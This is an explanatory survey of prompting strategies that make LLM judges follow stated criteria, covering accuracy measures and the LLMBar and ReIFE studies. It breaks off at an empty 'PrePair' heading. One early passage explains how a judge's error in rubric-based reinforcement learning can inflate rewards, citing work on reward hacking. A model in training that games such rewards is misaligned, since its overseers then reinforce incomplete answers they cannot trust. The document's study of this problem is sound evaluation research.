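# Prompting strategies that make LLM judges follow stated criteria

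## What an LLM judge does and how its adherence to criteria is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade an answer or compare several answers, usually written by another language model. Older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and they work badly on open-ended tasks such as summarization or conversation. Human graders do better, but they are slow and expensive. The practitioner's guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* gives these as the main reasons LLM judges have spread.

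*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) defines a judge as the combination of a base model and a prompting strategy, which is the way someone instructs or queries the model when it judges. Changing the prompting strategy doesn't change the model's weights (its trained parameters), so anyone who can send the model a prompt can try it.

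The prompt normally states at least one criterion, a single requirement for the answer, such as "the summary mentions the cost". A rubric is a written set of criteria, sometimes with a description of what earns each score. The judge also needs the text to be judged, and can be given a reference answer for comparison. It outputs a score, label or ranking, and can add an explanation or suggestions for improvement (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*).

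### Uses

Judges help to compare models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of 220 office-work tasks in which a panel of judges compares the files that different models produce. The company converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

LLM judges also grade individual outputs. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examines the medical answers that Google's AI Overviews show above search results. It graded 3,474 of these answers against 41,180 criteria from a rubric collection that physicians helped write. About 29,000 of the criteria described content an answer should contain, and the rest described content it should avoid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged each criterion in a separate request.

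The highest-stakes use of LLM judges is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that received higher rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applies this to medicine and science, with 7 to 20 criteria for each question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual way to calculate the reward. Each criterion has a weight, positive for a desired property and negative for a flaw. The reward is the sum of the absolute weights of the desired properties present and the flaws absent, divided by the sum of the absolute weights of all the criteria. If the weights are 5, 3 and −2, an answer that has the first property, lacks the second and avoids the flaw receives a reward of (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the judge wrongly marks the second property as present,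 the reward rises to 1.0, and training reinforces an incomplete answer.

Judges can also supply training data from much looser principles. Anthropic has its model Claude rank possible responses using a long document on Claude's intended values and behavior, and can train later versions of Claude on those rankings.

### Pairwise and pointwise judging

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In pointwise scoring, it receives one answer and returns a score or a yes/no verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical prompts for both. In the pointwise prompt, the judge is asked to write out its reasoning and then rate the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In the pairwise prompt, it is asked to pick the better of two answers based on much the same qualities.

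In a pairwise comparison, the judge does not have to decide what a score of 7 means, which helps with matters of taste such as tone. But the result is only relative, so an answer can win even when both answers violate the criterion. Pointwise verdicts suit requirements that an answer either meets or does not. One test by Artificial Analysis uses pass/fail checks for whether a model followed the task instructions and used the correct evidence, and pairwise comparisons for presentation and analytical quality.

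A pointwise judge with a rubric can assess each criterion in a separate request or assess them all in one request and return a verdict on each. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) runs both versions and treats separate requests as the primary one because of the halo effect, long documented in human raters, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the ratings on others.

### What adherence means and how it fails

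A judge adheres to a criterion when its verdict depends only on whether the answer meets that criterion. Suppose a shop asks a model to write to a customer whose parcel is late, and tells it not to offer a refund. One reply is warm and well organized. It apologizes, explains the delay, and promises the customer their money back. The other reads, "Your parcel is late. It should arrive on Thursday. Sorry for the wait." The criterion is that the reply offers no refund, so the plain reply should win. A judge that picks the warm one, perhaps commenting that it shows more empathy, has not adhered to the criterion. In pointwise scoring, the same failure would be a verdict of "satisfied" for the warm reply.

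A correct verdict does not prove adherence either. A judge that always prefers short answers would choose the plain reply without considering refunds. Length, polish and the order of the two answers can all affect a verdict, and a test can reveal the influence of such a feature only if the feature favors one answer and the criterion favors the other.

LLM judges can also confuse one criterion with another. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Its scores for one quality sometimes correlated more strongly with human scores for a different quality than with human scores for the same one. The researchers then damaged texts in 18 controlled ways, each meant to lower one quality without affecting unrelated ones (for example, adding spelling mistakes to worsen grammar),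 and found that even GPT-4 confused criteria. Both models are now old, but the design isolates this fault well.

Judges can also depart from the criteria when they combine their findings into an overall verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked judges to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. They measured how much of the variation in the overall verdicts the five separate scores could explain. The scores left 26% unexplained with GPT-4o-mini as the base model, and about 90% with DeepSeek-R1-32B in one configuration. Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate, because the prompt also told judges to consider how much each criterion should weigh in the domain at hand, and one formula fitted across all questions cannot capture weights that change between questions. But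 changing weights do not easily explain why conciseness, which was in the rubric, played no real part in the overall verdicts.

Sometimes a rubric doesn't determine which answer is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to "How can I get to campus?" One names two travel options and mentions the cost. The other selects a single option and stays within 12 words. Each meets two of the four criteria and fails the other two. If the criteria on options and cost weigh 0.35 each and the other two weigh 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. A rubric without weights supports neither result, so a judge that picks a winner has relied on a premise that isn't in the rubric, even if a human grader agrees with the verdict.

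### Prompting strategies

Researchers have tried to keep judges to the stated criteria in several ways:

- Rules are a fixed list of general instructions, the same for every item, for example to put honest execution of the instruction before everything else.
- A task-specific rubric from a person or a stronger model tells the judge what a good answer to this particular task must contain.
- With self-generated criteria, the judge writes its own criteria for the task before it judges.
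- A reference answer, which the judge itself, a stronger model or a person may have written, gives the judge something to compare against.
- Chain-of-thought prompting asks the judge to write out its reasoning before the verdict.
- Extended reasoning is the long reasoning that some models learn in training to produce before they answer, often with an adjustable effort setting.
- Judging one criterion at a time gives each requirement a request of its own.
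- Swapping shows the judge both orders of a pair and, in some versions, asks it to reconcile contradictory verdicts.
- Ensembling asks the same judge several times and takes the average score or the majority verdict.
- Discussion has several judges with different assigned roles debate a pair before they vote.
- Worked examples show the judge a few pairs with the correct verdicts before the real one.

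### Measures for pairwise judging

Researchers test a judge with a judge benchmark, a set of answers with trusted labels used to evaluate the judge rather than the models that wrote the answers. Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the labels. Because the order of the answers can affect a judge's verdict, careful studies show each pair in both orders and average the results.

Positional agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer after the two answers are swapped. Suppose a judge sees ten pairs in both orders. It is right both times on six pairs, right once on three, and wrong both times on one. That makes 12 + 3 = 15 correct verdicts out of 20, an accuracy of 75%. It picks the same answer both times on the six pairs it gets right twice and the one it gets wrong twice, so positional agreement is 7 out of 10, or 70%.

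The table adds three invented judges with simple habits, on ten pairs in which the longer answer is the better one four times.

| Judge | Right both times | Right once | Wrong both times | Accuracy | Positional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 6 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 70% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 4 | 0 | 6 | 40% | 100% |
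| Tosses a coin (on average) | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |

The judge that always picks the first answer has the same accuracy as the one that picks at random, so only positional agreement distinguishes them. High agreement alone doesn't show that a judge is good, since the judge that favors longer answers also has it. The two measures also constrain each other. When a judge changes its verdict after the answers are swapped, exactly one of its two verdicts is correct, so a judge with 70% positional agreement can be at most 85% accurate.

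### Measures for pointwise judging and ranking

Yes/no verdicts on single criteria need a different correction, because most answers meet most of their criteria. In *IF-RewardBench*, a benchmark by Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), the answers satisfy 74.6% of the constraints. A judge that returns "satisfied" every time, without reading the answers, would therefore be 74.6% accurate.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on satisfied criteria and the accuracy on violated criteria. For the judge that always says "satisfied", it is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing. A judge that correctly accepts 60 of the 75 satisfied criteria and catches 15 of the 25 violations has the same plain accuracy, 75%, but its balanced accuracy is (80% + 60%) / 2 = 70%. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports balanced accuracy for this reason.

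Real judges do lean towards approval. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators* describes an early experiment in which GPT-3.5 recognized more than 95% of the summaries that were consistent with their source, but only 30% to 60% of the inconsistent ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore between about 63% and 80%. Its plain accuracy would be much higher on a collection of mostly consistent summaries.

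When a judge ranks several answers, researchers often compare its ranking with the correct one using Kendall's rank correlation. This takes the number of pairs of answers that the two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and, if there are no ties, divides by the total number of pairs. The result runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one, with 0 for no relation. For example, a judge that ranks four answers and gets one of the six pairs the wrong way round scores (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

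### Preference benchmarks and compliance benchmarks

All of these measures depend on what the labels record. Many benchmarks record general preference, meaning which of two answers someone liked better. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tests judges on eight public sets of answer pairs and counts a judge as right when it gives the higher score to the answer that people or GPT-4 preferred.

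Human preference labels are noisy. Zeng and colleagues report that human annotators agreed on only 66% of pairs in the AlpacaFarm preference dataset and 63% in MT-Bench, where chance agreement would be 50%. The labels are also ambiguous, since an annotator may have preferred an answer for its length or tone. A judge that favors the same qualities will then score well even if it ignores the criteria in its prompt, while strictly following those criteria will lower a judge's score.

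Even when the annotators had a stated criterion, the judge may get a different one. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three studies that tested judges on the fluency ratings in SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries. In one study, the judge got no definition of fluency. In another, it got a definition written for that study. In the third, it got the annotators' definition with "disfluency", a term for interruptions in speech, mixed in. Agreement with the human ratings in such a test is weak evidence of whether the judge followed its instructions.

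Compliance benchmarks instead record whether an answer obeys a stated instruction or meets a stated criterion. LLMBar (Zeng et al.) contains 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other does not, though it may look attractive. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of a sample. A wrong verdict on a compliance benchmark means the judge failed to apply the requirement, so only benchmarks of this type test adherence directly. RubricEval and IF-RewardBench measure adherence to individual criteria.

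Objective labels alone are not enough to measure whether a judge follows stated criteria. *RLBFF* (2025) notes that two popular benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, mainly test whether answers are correct. A judge can pass much of such a test by knowing the subject. *RLBFF* also introduces PrincipleBench, which has 487 samples in which one answer fulfils a stated principle, such as clarity, and the other does not. It keeps only labels on which all three annotators agreed. A judge could still do well there if its habits happened to match the principles. *RewardAnything* (2025) addresses this with RABench, which supplies the principle explicitly and tests whether the judge's evaluation changes to fit it.

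## The first controlled comparison of strategies, on LLMBar

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar in 2023 to test whether a judge can recognize the answer that follows an instruction when the other answer looks better. They ran up to nine prompting strategies on each of five base models. Only the prompt changed within each base model, so any difference in accuracy comes from the prompt or from chance. The five models are long outdated, but researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *VERA* (2026), a method for estimating when a judge is reliable, includes it among five judging tests.

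### Construction of the pairs

The 100 natural pairs come from two existing preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and LLMEval². The researchers read each candidate pair and rewrote or discarded it if neither answer was objectively better. In one discarded pair, the instruction was to write a yes-or-no question, and the answers were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" Both comply, so the original label reflected only a personal preference.

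In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong answer departs from the instruction but tends to have a more polished tone, more detail or a neater format. The researchers produced these pairs in four ways:

- Neighbor (134 pairs): For each instruction, they searched the same dataset for one that was closely related but different in meaning. A weak model answered the original instruction. The wrong answer is a response to the related instruction, written by a stronger model or a person.
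- GPTInst (92 pairs): GPT-4 wrote the related instruction and ChatGPT answered it. One instruction asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the wrong answer neatly explains "bigger fish to fry".
- GPTOut (47 pairs): GPT-4 received the original instruction and tried to write an answer that seems right but is unhelpful or incorrect. It usually failed, either by answering correctly or by writing something obviously bad, which is partly why this subset is small.
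- Manual (46 pairs): The researchers wrote these themselves. To the question of what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017, one answer says that there was an independence referendum. The other is a long paragraph about Catalonia's culture, economy and politics that never mentions the event.

In Neighbor and GPTInst, the wrong answer is often a good answer to a different question, so a judge that relies mainly on writing quality will pick it.

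The researchers then applied adversarial filtering, which keeps only the items that an existing system gets wrong. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared each candidate pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts. If most of the eight favored the correct answer, the researchers dropped the pair. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected them where necessary. Because the filtering deliberately makes the set hard for ChatGPT, accuracy on these pairs is a poor measure of how often a judge errs in ordinary use.

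To check the labels, two of the paper's authors who had not curated the data judged 80 pairs. They agreed on 18 of 20 natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones, or 94% overall, so the adversarial pairs are no harder than the natural ones for a careful person who knows what to look for.

### The prompts

All the strategies build on a plain prompt. It shows the base model the instruction and the two answers, and tells it to select the best output for that instruction, without defining "best". The model must give a verdict with no explanation and no ties.

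The rules strategy inserts three rules for the judge before the pair. The first is to prioritize whether an answer "honestly/precisely/closely executes the instruction", and only then to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. The second is that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. The third is to be objective and ignore the order of the answers, because each is equally likely to be better.

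The first two rules state the criterion behind LLMBar's labels. A judge given the plain prompt has to guess that criterion, so comparing the plain prompt with the rules mostly measures how much stating it helps. The other strategies come closer to testing how to make a judge follow a criterion it already has.

With self-generated criteria, which Zeng and colleagues call metrics, the judge makes two requests to the base model. The first gives the model the instruction without either answer and has it write at most three short questions for judging an answer, most important first. This prompt also includes shortened versions of the first two rules and tells the model to make the questions specific to the instruction. The second request is the usual comparison prompt plus the questions and a note that the judge can base its evaluation on them. For the instruction "Give three tips for staying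 healthy", GPT-4 wrote questions about whether the answer gives exactly three tips, whether the tips are relevant and beneficial, and whether the answer avoids giving any other advice.

A self-generated reference also takes two requests. The base model first answers the instruction under a system prompt that asks for a concise response. The same model then receives a comparison prompt that includes this answer and attributes it to "a strong AI assistant". The request for concision may matter on LLMBar, because the wrong answer is the longer one in several of the published examples.

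The combined strategy uses the rules, the criteria and the reference together, which takes three requests for a verdict.

Chain-of-thought needs only one prompt. The judge must explain briefly, then end with a fixed sentence naming the better answer. The judge may not name the winner first, so that the explanation can influence the choice.

### One pair through the combined strategy

One Neighbor pair has the instruction "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4." The correct answer is just "96". The other answer explains how to find the surface area of any cube and gives the formula 6s², but never applies it to a side of 4. It was written for the related question "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" With the plain prompt, a judge may well prefer the explanation because it looks more helpful than a bare number.

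In the combined strategy, the judge first writes its questions. For this instruction, it might ask whether the answer gives the surface area for a side of 4, whether the figure is correct, and whether the answer leaves out unrequested material. (The paper does not include the actual questions for this pair.) The judge then solves the problem. A cube has six faces of area 4 × 4 = 16, so a correct reference would be 96. The last request gives the judge the rules, its questions, its reference and the two answers. The general formula fails the first question and contains no figure that matches the reference, so everything added to the prompt favors "96".

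The reference helps only if the judge can do the task. The weak model originally answered this instruction with 144, and the researchers corrected that answer by hand. A judge that made the same mistake would write a reference that matches neither answer.

### Results with GPT-4

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent, averaged over both orders of each pair. Every strategy except the plain prompt includes the rules.

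| Strategy | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| Rules | 95.5 | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| Rules, chain-of-thought | 94.5 | 75.0 | 83.2 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Rules, discussion | 91.5 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 68.1 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Rules, criteria | 93.0 | 83.2 | 89.7 | 73.4 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
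| Rules, reference | 95.5 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Rules, criteria, reference | 96.0 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 |

On the natural pairs, the plain prompt already does so well that no strategy can add much. On the adversarial pairs, the combined strategy gains 9.7 points. The rules alone account for 7.7 of these and take a few extra lines in the prompt. Criteria and a reference together add the other 2.0 points and triple the number of requests.

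This split depends on the order in which the strategies were added. Zeng and colleagues' code repository lists only two configurations without the rules, the plain prompt and a version of it that scores each answer separately, so these runs can't show how much criteria or a reference would have helped on their own. Criteria alone might have gained some of the same 7.7 points, since GPT-4's third question about the health tips is roughly the second rule applied to that instruction.

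Chain-of-thought scored 4.2 points lower than the rules alone. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often showed a stronger bias towards the superficially better answer. Swapping the order of the answers and then reconciling contradictory verdicts made GPT-4 more consistent but hardly changed its accuracy.

The combined strategy's effect also varies widely. It raises accuracy by 21.2 points on Neighbor but lowers it by 4.3 on GPTOut. One pair from GPTOut suggests a reason. The instruction is "Make up a nickname for me." One answer first asks for an interesting fact about the user, and the other offers the nickname "Nickname". The label favors the first answer because "Nickname" is not a real attempt. But a literal criterion, such as whether the answer supplies a nickname, would favor the second, and so would the rule that an answer should contain no less than the instruction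 asks for. Such rules and criteria work well for catching an answer to the wrong question, but less well for catching one that does the right task badly.

### Sampling error

With so few pairs, some of these differences could be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a random sample from a larger population of questions. If a judge has accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is approximately √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. Here n is the number of pairs. Each pair is judged in both orders, but GPT-4 picks the same answer both times for about 90% of pairs, so the second verdict adds little independent information.

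An accuracy of 81% on 319 pairs has a standard error of √(0.81 × 0.19 / 319), or about 2.2 percentage points. An accuracy of 75% on the 47 GPTOut pairs has a standard error of 6.3 points, so its 95% confidence interval is about 25 points wide.

The published adversarial average is the unweighted mean of the four subset scores, so the 46 Manual pairs count as much as the 134 Neighbor pairs. Its standard error is about 2.4 to 2.7 points, a little higher than if all 319 pairs counted equally. Counting them equally gives about 71.2% for the plain prompt, 81.0% with the rules and 84.5% with the combined strategy. The total gain is then 13.3 points, and the rules account for 9.9 of them, or about three-quarters.

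The difference between two strategies has its own standard error. If the two results were independent, it would be about 3.5 points for the published averages. But both strategies judge the same pairs, and a pair that is hard with one prompt is probably hard with the other. Miller gives the formula for this case:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × r)

Here r is the correlation between the two strategies' scores on individual pairs. If we assume r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.5 points.

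The combined strategy's 9.7-point gain is well beyond chance on either calculation. The rules' 7.7-point gain is just over two standard errors without the correction and about three with it. The top three strategies, at 82.0%, 82.6% and 82.8%, are too close to rank. The published averages also don't establish that criteria and a reference add anything to the rules, because the difference of 2.0 points is less than one standard error. Counting every pair equally raises the difference to 3.4 points, which might be significant in a proper paired test. The loss from chain-of-thought is also in doubt, at between one and two standard errors. Anyone could settle these cases by calculating the real correlations from the results stored in the repository.

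The gain on Neighbor is about four standard errors. The fall on GPTOut is four verdicts out of 94 and could easily be chance. The effect on Neighbor exceeds the effect on GPTOut by 25.5 points, with a standard error of roughly 10, so the difference between the two is unlikely to be chance.

Combining positional agreement with accuracy shows how often GPT-4 was right in both orders, in one, or in neither, which helps to identify where the gains come from.

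| Strategy | Right both times | Right once | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 67.6% | 11.0% | 21.4% |
| Rules | 76.3% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| Rules, criteria, reference | 76.9% | 11.8% | 11.3% |

With the rules, GPT-4 correctly judged many pairs in both answer orders that it had previously judged wrongly in both. Also asking for criteria and a reference further reduced the number of pairs it got wrong in both orders, but for most of those pairs, its verdict then depended on the order. The share it got right in both orders barely rose. These small shifts are subject to the same sampling error, but they don't suggest that the two extra requests made GPT-4 much more dependable.

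### The other base models

The paper's appendix repeats the comparison with Google's PaLM 2, the open models Falcon-180B and LLaMA-2-70B, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The figures are again averages on the adversarial sets, in percent, and every strategy except the first includes the rules.

| Base model | Plain prompt | Rules | Chain-of-thought | Criteria | Reference | Criteria and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
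| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 76.6 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 55.1 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| Falcon | 47.6 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
| LLaMA-2 | 32.6 | 37.1 | 39.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 43.4 |
| ChatGPT | 32.0 | 30.6 | 33.2 | 37.3 | 31.7 | 38.9 |

The base model matters far more than the prompt. With the plain prompt, the models are 41 points apart, and GPT-4 with the plain prompt beats PaLM 2 with any strategy in the table.

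ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 score well below the 50% expected from guessing. The filtering largely guarantees a low score for ChatGPT, since it removed the pairs that ChatGPT judges mostly got right. LLaMA-2 wasn't used in the filtering, so its low score suggests that the same superficial qualities bias both models. Falcon scores higher only because it often picks by position. With chain-of-thought, it picked the same output in both orders on only 11.5% of the adversarial pairs, which is enough to keep its accuracy close to 50%.

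The combined strategy improves on the plain prompt for all five models, by 3.7 to 10.8 points. This is the study's best evidence that the effect is not limited to GPT-4. But the rules' contribution with GPT-4 does not hold for the other models. The rules account for about half of the total gain for PaLM 2 and about 40% for LLaMA-2. ChatGPT's accuracy falls by 1.4 points with the rules alone, and it gains more than two points only with the strategies that include self-generated criteria. An earlier version of ChatGPT, from March 2023, gained 1.5 points from the rules. Differences this small may be due to chance, but these results do not show that general rules help a weak judge much.

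The effect of chain-of-thought varies just as much. Compared with the rules alone, adding it lowers PaLM 2's score by about 10 points and its positional agreement from 72.1% to 39.6%. ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 gain two or three points.

Zeng and colleagues write that the combined strategy improves every model on both the natural and the adversarial pairs. Their appendix contradicts this. On the natural pairs, LLaMA-2 drops negligibly, from 77.0% to 76.0%, but Falcon drops from 76.0% to 62.5%, and its positional agreement falls from 60% to 27%. The longer prompt, with its questions and third answer, may have been more than Falcon could handle.

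### Worked examples and separate scores

The researchers also tried adding one or two worked examples to the prompt with the rules. The first has an obvious correct choice, since one answer describes an ophthalmologist as a doctor who "pokes and prods at your eyes". The second is more like LLMBar's adversarial pairs. In it, a struggling PhD student asks for practical advice, and the wrong answer offers warm encouragement instead. GPT-4 scored 80.8% without examples, 79.7% with one and 79.5% with two. ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 changed by about a point at most, while Falcon lost nearly three points and became more consistent. Examples chosen to illustrate the particular traps in LLMBar might have worked better, but the researchers did not test any.

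In another variant, GPT-4 scored each answer separately from 0 to 9, and the answer with the higher score won. A tie counted as half right. The adversarial averages were 74.0% with the plain prompt, 80.8% with the rules, 81.2% with criteria added, 81.5% with a reference added and 82.4% with both. This sequence is nearly the same as in the pairwise test, and the rules again account for about four-fifths of the gain. The result shows that the gains do not require the judge to see both answers together, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the pairs and the base model are the same. GPTOut rose from 70.2% to 72.3% in this version, which is another reason not to read much into its earlier drop.

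ChatGPT was of little use for scoring answers separately because it gave both answers the same score on 41% to 62% of the pairs, depending on the subset and the prompt.

Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically to score answers, received a rubric for judging whether the answer follows the instruction honestly, with descriptions of five score levels. It averaged 47.7% on the adversarial pairs, about the same as guessing, so a clearly stated criterion was evidently not enough for this model. Its average rose to 59.7% when the prompt also included a reference answer by GPT-4, a much stronger model.

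### Harder sets

Zeng and colleagues built several smaller sets to see where GPT-4 would fail even with better prompts. They did not run the plain prompt on these sets, so the baseline is the prompt with rules.

The first set has 89 pairs with lexical constraints, such as using exactly 23 words or avoiding the letter "f". The prompt makes meeting the constraint the first priority, even if quality suffers. In each pair, one answer meets the constraint and the other is usually better written. GPT-4 scored 46.6% with the rules, 40.4% with chain-of-thought added and 55.6% with the combined strategy. The standard error is about 5 points, so even the best of these scores is indistinguishable from guessing. The other four models all scored below 50%.

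This failure is surprising because the criterion is very clear and a few lines of code could check it. The base models of 2023 handled text in chunks rather than letters and counted poorly, which may explain part of it. But a judge that couldn't tell which answer met the constraint would still be right about half the time, and LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT scored as low as 20%. These judges mostly chose the better-written answer despite the stated priority.

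In the second set, the instruction asks for an unhelpful response, and one of the two answers is unhelpful. GPT-4 scored 97.5% with the rules. ChatGPT rose from 20.3% to 69.5% with the combined strategy, but LLaMA-2 rose only from 5.9% to 16.1%. All the models scored above 94% with the rules when the same answers came with the ordinary instruction, which asks for a helpful response. So the weaker models could tell which answer was helpful, but didn't account for the request for an unhelpful one.

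Chain-of-thought sharply lowered two judges' scores on this set. PaLM 2 fell from 80.5% to 51.7%, and the March version of ChatGPT fell from 84.7% to 29.7%. In their written reasoning, the judges frequently ignored the request for an unhelpful response and argued, correctly but irrelevantly, that the other answer was more helpful. These drops are far larger than GPT-4's on the main benchmark, and they show how reasoning can lead a judge away from its criterion.

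The third set consists of two-digit additions in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. In base 9, 75 + 48 is 134. The wrong answer is presented as base-9 arithmetic but uses base 10 and gives 123. With the rules, GPT-4 was right only 21.3% of the time, so it usually chose the base-10 answer. Chain-of-thought raised its accuracy only to 22.2%, while the combined strategy raised it to 93.5%, by far the largest gain in the study.

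The study did not test criteria and reference separately on this set, so the cause of GPT-4's gain is unknown. The more obvious explanation is that GPT-4 solved each sum for its reference and compared the results. However, the researchers had deliberately selected sums that GPT-4 got wrong when it had no worked examples or only a few, so its references may often have been wrong too. GPT-4 may instead have relied on a criterion such as whether the answer really adds in base 9. The other models gained little or nothing, except LLaMA-2, which rose from 50.9% to 65.7%. With the rules, ChatGPT and Falcon had a positional agreement of 0% on these sums, meaning they chose the answer in the same position every time.

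### How far the results generalize

The researchers knew the benchmark when they designed their prompts, and they set aside no pairs for a final test. The second rule, against answers that contain more or less than the instruction asks for, closely matches the flaws in LLMBar's wrong answers. It would make judgments worse where users appreciate some unrequested context. The 7.7 points are therefore best read as the benefit of stating the right criterion for this benchmark, and the same three rules can't be expected to help as much elsewhere.

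On three preference benchmarks (FairEval, LLMEval² and MT-Bench), Zeng and colleagues found only small differences between the plain prompt and the combined strategy, and between weak and strong base models. This may be because the benchmarks' labels are noisy and often subjective, as the researchers argue. The strategies may also correct a fault that matters mainly when the wrong answers were chosen to exploit it. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

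LLMBar also tests only one criterion, instruction following, on pairs that have a clear winner. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran 13 newer models on the adversarial pairs and described the differences in quality between the answers as coarse-grained. In their own tests, judges were much less consistent when all the answers came from one capable model, as happens when a judge supplies rewards for training. A strategy that helps a judge reject an answer to the wrong question may do little when the answers are this close in quality.

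Five base models are also too few to predict which strategy will suit a sixth, particularly since the effects of rules and chain-of-thought differed among them. *ReIFE* (2024) addressed this by testing 15 prompting strategies on each of 25 open base models.

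## Experiments that cross many prompts with many judge models

*ReIFE* pairs each of 15 prompting strategies with each of 25 open base models. The resulting 375 judges are enough to test whether a strategy that helps one base model also helps others. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and range in size from 2 billion parameters (Gemma 2B) to 405 billion (Llama-3.1-405B).

The researchers tested every judge on four sets of answer pairs. Two are LLMBar's natural and adversarial pairs. The third has 200 pairs from MT-Bench, a preference benchmark with noisier labels. The fourth, InstruSum, has 411 pairs of summaries, all of them pairs on which every annotator agreed. Each InstruSum instruction contains an article and a specific requirement for the summary, about 1,150 words in total. A strategy's overall score is the unweighted mean of its four accuracies.

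The baseline is LLMBar's prompt with the rules included, so gains over it can be compared with the gains Zeng and colleagues got from adding criteria and references to the rules, but not with their total gains.

### Average gains

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 25 base models, for 11 of the 15 strategies. It omits a longer discussion, a form of swapping and two forms of voting.

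| Strategy | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrePair | 76.4 | 61.8 | 69.7 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Reference by GPT-4o | 76.7 | 58.0 | 70.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Criteria and reference | 76.6 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 67.6 |
| Criteria | 75.8 | 56.2 | 70.7 | 65.7 | 67.1 |
| Reference | 76.2 | 57.5 | 69.4 | 65.2 | 67.1 |
| Baseline (rules) | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
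| Chain-of-thought | 73.6 | 53.6 | 70.2 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Aspects, separate requests | 77.1 | 42.3 | 72.5 | 62.3 | 63.6 |
| Listing differences first | 71.2 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| Discussion, one round | 68.0 | 53.9 | 66.2 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Aspects, one request | 69.6 | 40.8 | 70.5 | 62.4 | 60.8 |

Using self-generated criteria and a reference together gains 1.4 points over the baseline on average, and PrePair gains 1.7. Both gains come entirely from LLMBar. Criteria and a reference add 4.8 points on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 1.9 on its natural pairs, but lose 0.7 on MT-Bench and 0.4 on InstruSum. PrePair adds 8.3 points on the adversarial pairs and 1.7 on the natural pairs, but loses 1.0 on MT-Bench and 2.2 on InstruSum.

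The 4.8-point gain is close to the earlier study's result, in which the same additions gained an average of 4.2 points beyond the rules across the five base models. The original result therefore replicates on the original pairs.

None of the other 14 strategies significantly beat the baseline on InstruSum, even though the baseline's score of 66.0% left plenty of room for improvement. InstruSum's labels are unanimous and concern instruction following, so noisy labels alone probably do not explain why Zeng and colleagues saw little benefit on preference benchmarks. The result suggests that the strategies mainly correct the fault that LLMBar's adversarial pairs exploit, although InstruSum's long inputs may also have made criteria and references less useful.

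### PrePair

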